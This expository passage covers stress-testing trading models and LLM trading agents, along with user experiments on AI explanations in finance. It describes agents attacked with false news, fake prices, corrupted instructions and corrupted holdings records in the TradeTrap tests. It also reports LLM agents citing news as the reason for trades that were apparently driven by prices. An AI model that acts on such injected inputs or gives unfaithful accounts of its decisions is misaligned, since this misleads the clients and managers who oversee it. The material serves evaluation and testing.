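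Sparviero and Viola's method spreads a shock evenly over time. A 30 per cent fall over 20 days becomes a fall of about 1.8 per cent a day, and in the simplest version the shocked asset falls by the same percentage every day. This matters little if the holdings are fixed. But a trading model that measures turbulence by how much daily returns vary would detect no variation in the shocked asset and classify a crash as a calm market. The tester needs uneven paths to find out what such a model does in turbulence.

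One solution is to generate many paths. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* ran a risk-aware agent in 120 synthetic markets, some with sudden jumps and unusually frequent extreme returns. The agent did better than buying and holding in 84 per cent of them, by 15 percentage points on average. A separate set of 30 runs tested the effect of a fault. Delayed orders cut the agent's advantage over buying and holding from 13.7 points to 2.6. A manager would learn from this that most of the advantage depends on fast execution, which an explanation of the forecasts could not reveal.

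### Changing one input at a time

To find out which condition causes a change in position, the tester keeps everything else the same and changes only that condition. The calm/turbulent model has two inputs with two values each, so four runs cover everything:

| Market | Prices rising | Prices falling |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 100 | −100 |
| Turbulent | −50 | 50 |

If the market turns turbulent while prices are rising, the model switches from a long position of 100 units to a short position of 50, so it sells 150 units. The tester has found this switch without access to the rule, whereas volatility's Shapley value for today's position was only 7.5 units.

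She needs all four runs because the effects of falling prices and turbulence do not add up. Compared with a calm, rising market, falling prices alone lower the position by 200 and turbulence alone lowers it by 150. In a turbulent, falling market the model holds 50, rather than the −250 that adding the two effects would give. With 20 inputs of two values each, changing them one at a time takes 21 runs, changing every pair takes another 190, and trying every combination takes more than a million. Four runs are enough here partly because the model's position does not depend on what it already holds. For a trading agent, the tester has to repeat each run from different starting positions.

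When an input is continuous, she can search for the level at which the order changes. The fund with $3 million of one company's shares bought $2 million more at a weekly volatility of 4 per cent and sold at 8.5. It still buys at the midpoint, 6.25, so she next tries halfway between 6.25 and 8.5. Eight such steps locate the change to within 0.02 points, at about 8.2 per cent. A second search shows that the purchase starts to shrink at about 6.3 per cent, where the position limit stops determining the order. With these two numbers, the manager can predict the trade at any volatility as long as the forecast stays the same. The search assumes that the model switches only once within the range, so it would miss a model that also sold in a narrow range around 5 per cent.

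The same method can test the reasons that language-model agents give. Wang reran two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, without headlines. In the original runs, the agents had cited news for 29 per cent of their decisions, but removing the headlines changed their returns by an average of only −0.3 percentage points (95 per cent interval −3.4 to +2.7). With headlines, the agents sold 31.4 per cent of the holdings that had bad news and 20.3 per cent of their other holdings. Without headlines, they still sold 31.2 per cent of the holdings that had bad news. They were probably reacting to prices, so a client who read that the agent had sold because of a profit warning would often have been misinformed.

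The headlines still had an effect, but it does not show in the averages. Without them, Luna held 13.9 percentage points more of its money in shares, and Gemini held 6.4 points less. A manager who tested one of these models could not apply the result to the other.

### False news and faulty records

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) changed one part of a trading agent's surroundings at a time to see what happens when its information is wrong. They tested an adaptive agent, which chooses its own data and tools, and a procedural agent, which always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and execution. Both started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq shares during one October, without trading costs. The table gives the results for the adaptive agent.

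| | No added news | True news | False news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 7.81% | 11.59% | 5.26% |
| Volatility | 13.70% | 30.19% | 18.49% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 2.33% | 4.67% | 4.92% |
| Largest holding, on average | 26.07% | 43.37% | 40.63% |
| Largest holding, at its peak | 39.17% | 79.66% | 77.13% |

True news raised the agent's return but more than doubled the volatility, and at one point the agent had almost 80 per cent of its money in a single share. False news lowered the return and left the holdings almost as concentrated. A manager who looked only at the return would have missed the risk that true news added.

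Each figure comes from a single run over one month, so chance may explain part of the differences. Even with nothing wrong, the procedural agent's volatility was 9.29 in one version of the test and 5.70 in another, although its returns were similar, at 0.91 and 0.99 per cent. With false news it returned 5.83 per cent. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal result, but both published figures for normal conditions are below 1 per cent. Its largest holding never exceeded 19 per cent, which fits their view that the fixed stages limit the damage.

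Corrupted instructions affected the adaptive agent more than false news did. Its return fell to 0.89 per cent, and it made 391 trades instead of 47. These results omit trading costs. If each trade were worth $500 and cost 0.05 per cent, 391 trades would cost about $98, or 2 per cent of the starting money, turning the gain into a loss.

The most extreme results came from errors in the agents' records of their own holdings. The adaptive agent kept buying a particular share because its record wrongly showed that it held none. Its return rose to 9.83 per cent because prices were rising, so a test that scored only returns would have counted the fault as an improvement. The procedural agent kept selling because its record wrongly showed that it always had a holding. It built up short positions worth several times its capital and lost 61 per cent in the month.

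The procedural agent's Sharpe ratio for that month was 1.98, which would normally be excellent. The ratio uses the average of the daily returns, which can be positive even when the account loses money. A loss of 50 per cent followed by a gain of 60 per cent averages +5 per cent a day but leaves 80 per cent of the starting amount.

In another test, false prices showed Microsoft and Apple falling by about 60 per cent in a day. The adaptive agent spent 78 per cent of its cash on the two shares, then sold everything when the false prices recovered. The next day it did nothing, because it wrongly treated the Apple shares as still in its portfolio. Wang's agents, by contrast, sold during a real crash that lasted weeks, so a manager should not assume that an agent will respond to a sudden fall as it would to a slow one.

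### Searching for the conditions behind a loss

All these tests start from a condition and measure what happens. Reverse stress testing starts from an outcome, such as a loss that would close the fund, and looks for conditions that could cause it. According to work cited in *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models* (2022), this approach is attractive because it is hard to think of scenarios that are both realistic and dangerous.

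Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, look for the most likely conditions among those that cause a large enough loss:

x* = arg max f(x | L(x) ≥ ℓ)

Here x is a set of market conditions, L(x) is the loss they cause, ℓ is the smallest loss of interest, and f is the probability density of x, which is higher for more likely conditions.

Suppose a tester searches for the conditions in which the calm/turbulent model would lose $300 or more in a day. Daily price changes follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of $1 in a calm market and $4 in a turbulent one. In a calm market the model holds 100 units long or short, so the price has to move $3 against it, which happens on about 0.13 per cent of calm days. In a turbulent market it holds only 50 units, so the price has to move $6, but this happens on 6.7 per cent of turbulent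 days. Although only one day in ten is turbulent, about 85 per cent of these losses occur on turbulent days. Half of the losses occur when the model is short and the price rises, so a tester who tried only market falls would miss them.

The answer depends on the assumed probabilities, which nobody can estimate well because extreme conditions are rare. If the standard deviation in turbulence were $2 instead of $4, turbulent days would account for only 10 per cent of the large losses.

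According to *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026), researchers have developed quantitative reverse stress testing mainly for market-risk portfolios. For many of these portfolios, the loss can be calculated with a formula. For a trading model that changes its holdings from day to day, the tester usually has to run the model on one market path after another, and the search may stop at one dangerous path and miss a likelier one.

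Another program can search for the conditions in which a trading model does badly. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a trained adversary sets the volatility and order flow, within fixed limits, while an agent trades as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time and earning the gap between its two prices. One agent that had never trained under such conditions earned more against the adversary than in a fixed market. The paper treats this as a sign that the agent can adapt, but heavier order flow may have brought it more business, and an adversary that leaves its target better off has not found the target's weak points. Passing such a test is reassuring only if the same adversary has caused losses elsewhere.

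Developers can also improve a model by retraining it on the conditions where it performs worst. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) starts with 256 invented sequences of market regimes and retrains a market maker with extra training on those where it performed worst. No sequence can make up more than 5 per cent of the training, and new ones regularly replace the easiest. In both stress tests, average profit rose and varied less. However, the training sequences came from the same two generators as the tests, so the gain may not carry over to a third kind of market.

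### Markets that respond

In a replay, the order to sell 150 units leaves the price unchanged. Suppose many funds use the calm/turbulent rule and their combined orders determine whether the price rises or falls. When a rising market turns turbulent, every fund sells 150 units and the price falls. Momentum is now negative, so each fund's target becomes 50 and it buys 100 units. The price rises, the target returns to −50, and the funds all sell again. The swings continue for as long as the market counts as turbulent, and may themselves keep it turbulent. This cycle does not appear in the four runs, although they describe each fund correctly.

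Finding such effects requires a simulated market in which prices or other traders react. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) uses a simulated market with changing regimes rather than historical data, partly because historical data do not react to the agent's orders. *TradeFM* (2026) describes a model trained on trading records to generate a realistic flow of orders. A tester can insert a very large order and run the simulation many times to find the range of prices that might follow.

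Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, simulated investors who can withdraw from a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them choose whether to redeem (cash in their share) or stay. An investor who redeems gets 1. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay her, which hurts those who stay. They get

[(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)] × 2θ

where W is the number who redeem and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems but only 0.79 if all the others do, so the best choice depends on what the others choose. At θ = 0.8, staying pays at least 1.05 whatever they do, so everyone should stay.

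Anand and colleagues first used agents trained by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. These agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed in the fund when it was higher. The researchers then added default risk: with probability θ, the fund's investments doubled in value, and otherwise those who stayed got nothing. The average payoffs were the same as before, so the choice should not have changed. But the agents now tended to redeem even at high values of θ, where they would have done better by staying.

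This happens because the agent replaces a tenth of its old estimate with the latest result after every attempt. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the agent has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row lower the estimate to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The agent then redeems, and since it experiments less as training goes on, it rarely collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary for the European Central Bank, compares this to Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then never sits on one again, even a cold one.

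The other investors were 30 copies of a language model, DeepSeek R1, with identical instructions. Default risk hardly affected them. They all redeemed when θ was low and all stayed when it was high, but in the middle range some redeemed and others stayed. Their written reasoning contained different predictions of what the others would do. When each copy instead received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, they all reasoned the same way and redeemed close to the level theory predicts.

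When the researchers tested one agent of each type alone, without default risk, both switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.5, the correct level for a lone investor. That test would not have revealed either problem. The simulation is far simpler than a real fund, with one decision, one language model and investors who know the payoffs or learn them over 500,000 rounds. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), a similar project, states that its results are not forecasts of real crises. Such simulations are more useful for showing how a run could start than for estimating how likely one is.

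### A behavioural profile

A manager can combine the results of these tests into a profile of the model's losses, turnover, concentration, exposure in each regime and trigger points. A useful measure of exposure is beta, the percentage by which the portfolio tends to move when the market moves by 1 per cent. The table shows two agents' average returns, and their betas in brackets, from Wang's runs with hidden names.

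| | 2026 rise | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% (0.35) | −3.7% (0.29) | +0.9% (0.30) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% (0.70) | −8.4% (0.46) | +13.7% (0.47) |
| US share market | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

Gemini earned slightly less than Luna in 2026 while taking about twice as much market risk, measured by beta. Luna's exposure hardly varied between regimes. A client who compared only their returns would find little difference between them.

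However, averages over a whole year can understate losses in a crash. The two betas for 2020 average about 0.39, so a loss of about 13 per cent would be expected when the market fell by a third. In a set of six runs of these models, the loss from peak to low was 16.6 per cent. The agents entered the crash with 90 per cent of their money in shares but had only 11 per cent in shares at the low. A profile should therefore also give the exposure at the start of a shock and how long the model takes to reduce that exposure.

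Tests are also needed to show how an instruction changes the profile. Wang told Luna to keep 30 per cent in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. Its share in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by 30.3 percentage points on average, and its largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. Wang takes this as evidence that agents carry out rules reliably. But the rule allowed 70 per cent in stocks, and the agents in the main study held only about half their money in stocks on average. If Luna's usual share was similar, it cut its holdings much further than the rule required, so the wording was enough to predict a cut but not its size.

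The profile needs testing before anyone relies on it. The tester can measure the manager's understanding directly by holding back some scenarios, asking her to write down the position she expects in each, and then running the model. If the manager of the $100 million fund knows only that higher volatility leads to selling, she will wrongly predict a sale at 7 per cent, where the fund still buys, but a smaller amount. She will predict correctly if she knows both trigger points.

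### What a passed test leaves open

A test shows how a model behaves only under the conditions tested. If a model avoids large losses in 100 scenarios chosen at random, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would suffer them in fewer than 3 per cent of scenarios from the same source. To rule out a failure that occurs in one scenario in 1,000 with the same confidence, she would need about 3,000 runs. Neither result applies to conditions that the source never produces. She can infer how the model behaves between tested points only if she knows something about its trading rule, such as that the position changes smoothly with volatility. This is one reason to combine these tests with a readable model.

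Testing in a simulated market adds the risk that a model passes only because the simulator is wrong. *TradeFM* reports that its simulator produces plausible price paths, but this doesn't show that prices would respond correctly to an order larger than any in the simulator's training data, which is the kind of order a stress test would use. Testers can check the simulator against the few real episodes with large orders, but there may be none for the most extreme cases.

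Language models pose a further problem because they may have memorised what happened in the replayed period. Wang asked Luna how individual shares had moved during 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Luna got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53 per cent of the time. An agent that has memorised a crash could sell in time during the replay but fail to do so in the next crash.

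Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to remove the advantage a model gains from remembering the period it is tested on. Their method has the model answer once with the day's data and once from memory, given only the share's name and the date. It then adjusts the first answer away from the second, more strongly when the model seems unusually sure of what it remembers. For the most affected of five small models, the correction lowered the average return in a 2010–2020 replay by 67 per cent. For the three larger models, it changed returns little in 2025, after the training data ended. This suggests that much of the lost return came from memory, although the correction may also have removed some sound reasoning. The test used five of the largest US companies, which models probably remember best.

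*Agentic Trading* describes another remedy, which is to hide the names and dates. In Wang's study, this also changed the agents' behaviour. Beta was higher with real names in 38 of 43 paired runs, and the average increase over all 43 was 0.21. An agent with a beta of 0.3 in the hidden version would therefore take about 70 per cent more market risk under normal trading conditions. Luna's forecasts were no better with real names, so memory does not seem to explain the difference. A manager should therefore use the hidden runs to check for memory and take the exposure figures from runs with real names, preferably in a period after the model's training data end.

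Retraining or a supplier's new version of a language model can make any profile out of date. The manager can rerun the same scenarios on the new version and compare the positions, for example to check that the fund still starts selling at 8.2 per cent volatility. For a language-model agent, she has to run both versions several times, because two runs of the same version may differ as much as runs of different versions. She should also withhold some scenarios from the developers, who could otherwise train the new version to pass them.

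## Experiments with investors and other users of explanations

A tester can directly measure how well a manager understands a trading model by having her write down the positions she expects it to take before the model runs. Experiments on explanations rarely do this. Most record whether people like an explanation, trust the model more after seeing it, or follow the model's advice.

An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others. If the manager of the $100 million fund gets a chart of attributions with every order, she may find the chart clear and still distrust the model. Or the chart may impress her so much that she stops questioning the orders, even though she does not know that the fund starts to sell when weekly volatility passes 8.2 per cent. Following the model helps her when the order is right but hurts her when it is wrong, so it is not a success in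 itself.

According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies with non-experts typically measure how well people perform a task with explanations, whether they know when to trust the model, or how well they say they understand it. None of these measures requires users to predict the model's output, and Portelli's 12 novices did not have to either.

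### A trial with real clients

The best evidence on investors comes from a robo-advisor, an online service whose algorithm recommends a portfolio. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a 105-day randomised trial on the platform of a leading French firm, with clients who were investing their own money.

Each client fills in a questionnaire about her finances, investment horizon, need for cash and attitude to risk. The algorithm turns the answers into a risk score from 2 to 10, which determines the portfolio. At a score of 2, the portfolio has 15 per cent in shares and most of the rest in funds that protect the capital. Shares make up 70 per cent of the portfolio at a score of 8 and all of it at 10. The client can accept the recommended score or pick another before she signs.

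The platform assigned users at random to see either the recommendation alone or the recommendation with a bar chart of the factors behind the score. The data cover 4,645 contracts, 2,291 with the chart and 2,354 without. Clients accepted the recommended score in 55.26 per cent of contracts with the chart and 54.63 per cent without it (p = 0.666).

The difference was 0.63 percentage points, with a rough 95 per cent interval from −2.2 to +3.5. The true interval is a little wider because some of the 3,856 clients signed more than one contract. A small effect is therefore still possible, but a gain of five or ten points is very unlikely. After adjustment for age, income, financial knowledge and other traits, the chart multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.01, with an interval from about 0.88 to 1.17.

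The chart made no clear difference to anything else that Boulu-Reshef and colleagues measured. Clients who saw it opened the page for changing the score about as often as those who did not, and those who changed their score moved it about as far. Among the 448 contracts with a safer portfolio than recommended, desktop users who saw the chart seemed to lower their score further, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for earlier use of the platform. Phone users had 37 per cent higher odds of accepting than desktop users, but the researchers did not assign devices at random, so the phone itself may not be the cause.

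The firm's scoring rule is fully visible to its designers, and the chart came directly from that rule, without SHAP, LIME or a surrogate. An explanation that misreported the model therefore can't account for the poor result, though it could in many other studies.

But the chart described the average client with a given score, so it was not personal. Suppose one client scores 8 because he won't need his savings for 30 years, and another because she is wealthy and comfortable with risk. Both see the same bars. The bars may also have been hard to read. They were meant to show how much each factor mattered, but because the ends of the scale had labels such as "short-term" and "long-term", the bars could easily be mistaken for typical answers.

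Many clients also seem to have known what they wanted. Scores from 7 to 9 made up about 72 per cent of the contracts, but clients accepted these scores much less often than others, and fewer than 40 per cent accepted a score of 9. Of the clients who rejected a score of 8, nearly three-quarters in each group chose 10, the all-share portfolio. If they had already decided on 10, an explanation of why the algorithm chose 8 would hardly have mattered to them.

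The trial does not settle whether the chart improved understanding, because the researchers did not test what clients had learned from it. Acceptance of the score is a poor substitute for such a test. A good explanation should help a client notice and reject a score that misjudges her, but reassure a client whose score fits, so the two effects could cancel out. The researchers looked for groups that responded differently and found estimated effects close to zero for nearly everyone. This argues against large opposite effects linked to recorded traits, but those traits did not include whether the score suited the client.

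Another limit is that the chart explained a risk profile chosen once, not a series of trades. The data include only signed contracts, so they omit anyone who saw the chart and left without signing. The two groups signed similar numbers of contracts, which is mildly reassuring if the platform divided users evenly. The firm's confidentiality rules and schedule kept the researchers from preregistering the trial, so readers can't compare the analysis with an earlier plan.

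### Advice without reasons

A pension experiment suggests that clients do not simply ignore algorithmic advice. If they did, explaining it would change little. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, both fixed in advance, and could revise the portfolio. Half of the recommendations came with a short rationale.

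About 81 per cent of the participants revised their portfolios. Of those, 95 per cent moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half the suggested amount. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. If one had suggested 70 per cent in shares and the other 30, participants' final holdings would have differed by about 15 percentage points. Participants received one of the two recommendations at random, so they took on more or less risk for reasons unrelated to their own circumstances. The rationales did not detectably change how much of the advice participants followed.

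Some users may hardly read the explanations they are given. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online participants to predict whether students would complete their degrees. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in three of the four groups), and then made a final choice. In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option inside one explanation, and about 87 per cent missed it. In 44.8 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

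The researchers concede that they made the instruction too hard to find. It also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, and participants generally spent about 46 per cent less time on a suggestion when it agreed with them. This habit is efficient but would be risky in a fund, because a manager who reads explanations only when she disagrees with an order will miss the orders that she and the model both get wrong.

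Participants improved from 65.5 per cent correct on their own to 72.3 per cent after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI was right in about 73 per cent of cases, so they would have done at least as well by always copying it.

### When following does harm

Testing whether explanations help people reject bad advice requires an AI that is often wrong, so Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, set theirs to be right half the time. In March 2025, 200 online participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. For 102 of them, the answer came with a SHAP chart. The researchers counted harmful switches, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

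Participants made on average 1.0 harmful and 0.6 helpful switches, so consulting the AI left them slightly worse off. The published correlation between seeing a chart and harmful switching is 0.105, which corresponds to about 0.29 more harmful switches per person over the twelve cars. Chance would produce a gap this large roughly 14 times in 100, so the chart's overall effect is uncertain.

Matschak and colleagues base their main conclusion on a statistical model of how the harm might come about. Participants who saw a chart found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with more harmful switches. Together, these two indirect links between perceived transparency and harmful switches come to +0.43 on a standardised scale. Among participants who trusted the AI's competence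 equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches, a direct link of −0.26. Adding the direct and indirect links gives a net link of +0.17 between perceived transparency and harmful switches.

This account of how an explanation can do good and harm at once is believable, but the experiment only partly tests it. The researchers randomised the charts but only measured attitudes, using a questionnaire after the task. A participant who had changed several answers to match the AI might have called it competent to justify herself, so the switching could have caused the trust. The link between the chart and perceived transparency was also modest, at 0.19.

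An older experiment, *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), found that explanations made people follow the AI less. In it, 607 people played an investment game. The investor could keep 10 units of money or hand them to a borrower, who would either repay 20 or keep everything. The investor saw ten of the borrower's characteristics, such as patience, competitiveness and gender, and an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. The AI was right about 70 per cent of the time. One group also saw LIME bars showing how each characteristic affected the prediction.

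Participants overrode the prediction in 27.8 per cent of cases when they saw the bars and 22.6 per cent when they did not. One sentence in the paper says that explanations made people more likely to rubber-stamp predictions, but these figures show the opposite. Participants who saw the bars relied on the AI less, even though both groups thought it about equally accurate. Whether the extra overriding helped would depend on whether the predictions they overrode were wrong.

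The experiment's more original part compared investors' choices before and after they used the AI. While the bars were visible, participants gave more weight to competitiveness, which LIME marked as most important, and less to agreeableness, which it marked as unimportant. They later decided again, without the AI, about the borrowers they had seen at the start. The extra weight on competitiveness largely remained, but agreeableness, one of the traits they had relied on most at first, regained its old influence.

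Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports an existing belief and discount evidence against it. It appeared mainly among participants who thought the AI was right at least 75 per cent of the time, since the others hardly changed their beliefs. In a further check, only people who had not ranked agreeableness first gave it less weight afterwards. This is consistent with their interpretation, but the difference between these people and the rest was not significant.

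Participants also used an explanation of the model to draw conclusions about borrowers, and Oh and Jin warn against this kind of inference from a model to the world. Participants got no feedback on their investments that could correct a false conclusion. A portfolio manager might similarly read a year of attributions, remember the ones that support her view of momentum, and grow more confident in a signal whose importance the model had overestimated.

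### Arguments from language models

A written argument may persuade more than a bar chart. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to Indian engineering entrance exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an argument but usually could not solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

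| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help. The table supports this less firmly than they suggest. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points but of right answers by 13.6, so people told the two apart somewhat better than with no explanation. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3 per cent,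 compared with 43.9 per cent for the one-sided argument and 40.9 per cent for arguments on both sides.

The groups are also small. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points. The drop in accepted wrong answers from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent, the main evidence for two-sided arguments, is only about one standard error. A fund could easily try this by asking for the case against each order along with the case for it, but this experiment does not establish that two-sided arguments work.

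Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5 per cent of the full reasoning texts. Yet the one-sided arguments came from a different model, which wrote them to defend answers the AI had already given. Participants gave the highest ratings to the explanations least connected to the AI's reasoning. When they found a full reasoning text helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time, although half of all the answers were wrong.

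### Ranges instead of points

A counterfactual can describe a single changed case or a range of them. For the fund, a single-point version might be "the fund would sell if volatility were 9 per cent". An interval version, "the fund would sell at any volatility from 8.5 to 10 per cent", gives the reader more information, although the reader still can't tell from it that selling starts at 8.2 per cent. Günther and colleagues' theory also favours explanations that cover a region.

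Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested both versions on 236 online participants, with Dutch house prices as the subject. The counterfactuals described changes that would have lowered the AI's valuation by €50,000. A third group saw SHAP values and a fourth got no explanation. Everyone did three tasks:

- In the first, participants saw the AI's valuation and the explanation, and estimated the true price.
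- In the second, they saw only the facts about the house, and estimated both the true price and the AI's valuation.
- In the third, they chose whether to let the AI value the house or do it themselves.

In the first task, people shown interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than those shown no explanation. Errors with single-point counterfactuals (p = 0.079) or SHAP values (p = 0.163) did not differ significantly from errors with no explanation. In the third task, the interval group handed the decision to the AI more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

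Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals improve understanding and that single-point counterfactuals do not. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because results for the two kinds did not differ significantly from each other. The first task also does not measure understanding as defined earlier. Participants could see the AI's valuation, which was generally more accurate than their own, so anyone who moved closer to it would make smaller errors without learning how the AI worked.

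The second task measured understanding, because participants had to predict the AI's output without seeing it. No explanation made a significant difference to their predictions, even though participants had already seen 20 valuations with explanations and were shown the AI's answer and explanation after each new prediction. With about 59 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved predictions of a model's answers, but their predictors were other language models. These may use a written explanation better than an online participant working through 70 houses.

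### Designing what the user sees

In the working draft *Transparency Features in Robo-Advice*, Jonaityte (2026) looks for a wider pattern in automated investment advice. A search returned 1,000 records, but she bases her empirical claims on seven studies that she read in full. She finds that extra information has drawbacks as well as benefits. In one of the studies, a brief summary of an algorithm's past accuracy could raise trust without making people follow its advice less, while a detailed presentation reduced how much advice they took. In another, bad advice lowered trust sharply, but people did not necessarily trust near-perfect advice more than moderately good advice.

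A third study found that having a person check automated decisions made people more willing to use them but made the decisions less accurate, a finding relevant to supervisors' doubts about human review. These results provide little evidence about explanations, because only one of the seven studies concerns explanatory material, and it tested a pension dashboard that did not give automated advice. Jonaityte's recommendation of short, layered information with access to human help is sensible but still needs testing.

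People's preferences can also conflict with what helps them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed them down and left them less satisfied, and another of 36 people who wanted more explanations. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and co-authors on designs that force users to think, for example by having them decide for themselves before they see the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less, so a firm that chose its interface by satisfaction survey would probably have rejected them.

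Some users would rather not see an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's risk predictions. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants overrode its profitable recommendations more often. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They did this less when the explanations seemed purely financial. Most attributions for a trading model are purely financial, so such avoidance may be rare in trading. However, a manager paid on returns could have a similar motive not to ask whether a profitable trade relied on an inside tip.

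### The missing experiments

Almost all these participants were members of the public. No published experiment seems to have tested whether explanations help professional traders or fund managers predict what a trading model will do. The nearest evidence from people who work with such systems comes from *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, which used 20 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, held between April and November 2025. Interviews can show what people want from explanations, but not whether the explanations work. Ioannou, Tavalaei and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explainability In AI-Driven Financial Decision Making*, ran an experiment that measured consumers' intention to follow financial advice. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, also tested non-experts, on decisions that are hard for both people and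 AI.

Professionals might respond differently. They have more time and more at stake than someone paid a few dollars to take a survey, and they can check an explanation against other evidence. They may also hold stronger beliefs, the kind that investors in the repayment game were unwilling to give up. In the exam experiment, participants who said they knew the answer at once judged correctly 80 per cent of the time with the answer alone and 61.5 per cent with arguments for and against it, the reverse of the overall pattern. Few judgements fall into that category, so the reversal may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that what helps a novice will help an expert.

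None of these experiments compares explanations with scenario results either. The calm/turbulent model illustrates why that comparison would be worth making. One group could see today's Shapley values of 92.5 and 7.5, and another could see the table of positions from the four test runs. If both groups were asked what the model would do in a turbulent market, the second could look up the answer. A fair test would therefore have to use conditions missing from the table, such as a market halfway between calm and turbulent.

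## What failures and supervision of deployed trading systems show

Evidence about professionals has to come from outside the experiments, and the record of deployed trading systems shows some of the problems that professionals failed to foresee. Four cases are documented well enough to assess what would have exposed the problem beforehand. The candidates are an explanation of individual trades, a readable model, a scenario test, and an operational control, which is a limit or check that works regardless of why the model made a decision.

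The four cases are a biased sample because they became public through large losses or official penalties, so they can't be used to estimate how often trading models fail. Supervisors investigate breaches of rules, and most of the rules concern controls, so they will tend to report missing controls. A model that cost its clients 1 per cent a year by trading on noise would probably never appear in such a report.

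### A readable strategy in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares with mathematical models suffered the worst losses in their history. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 per cent in a week, according to press reports at the time. The losses began on 7 and 8 August, when the US share market as a whole rose. The funds did not publish their models, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy in their place:

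wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N

Here wᵢ is the position in share i, Rᵢ is its return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return of all the shares and N is the number of shares. If three shares returned 4, 1 and −2 per cent, the average is 1 per cent. The strategy sells the first share short, takes no position in the second and buys an equal amount of the third. It makes money when the previous day's losers outperform the previous day's winners.

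This one-line rule lost 6.85 per cent from 7 to 9 August, a fall of 7.6 standard deviations based on the previous year's volatility, and regained 5.92 per cent on 10 August. The real funds had borrowed to enlarge their positions. A fund with positions four times the rule's would have lost about 27 per cent of its capital over those three days. It would have regained about 24 percentage points on the fourth day if it had kept those positions, but only 12 if it had halved them to limit its risk. Many of the funds cut their positions during the week and missed part of the rebound.

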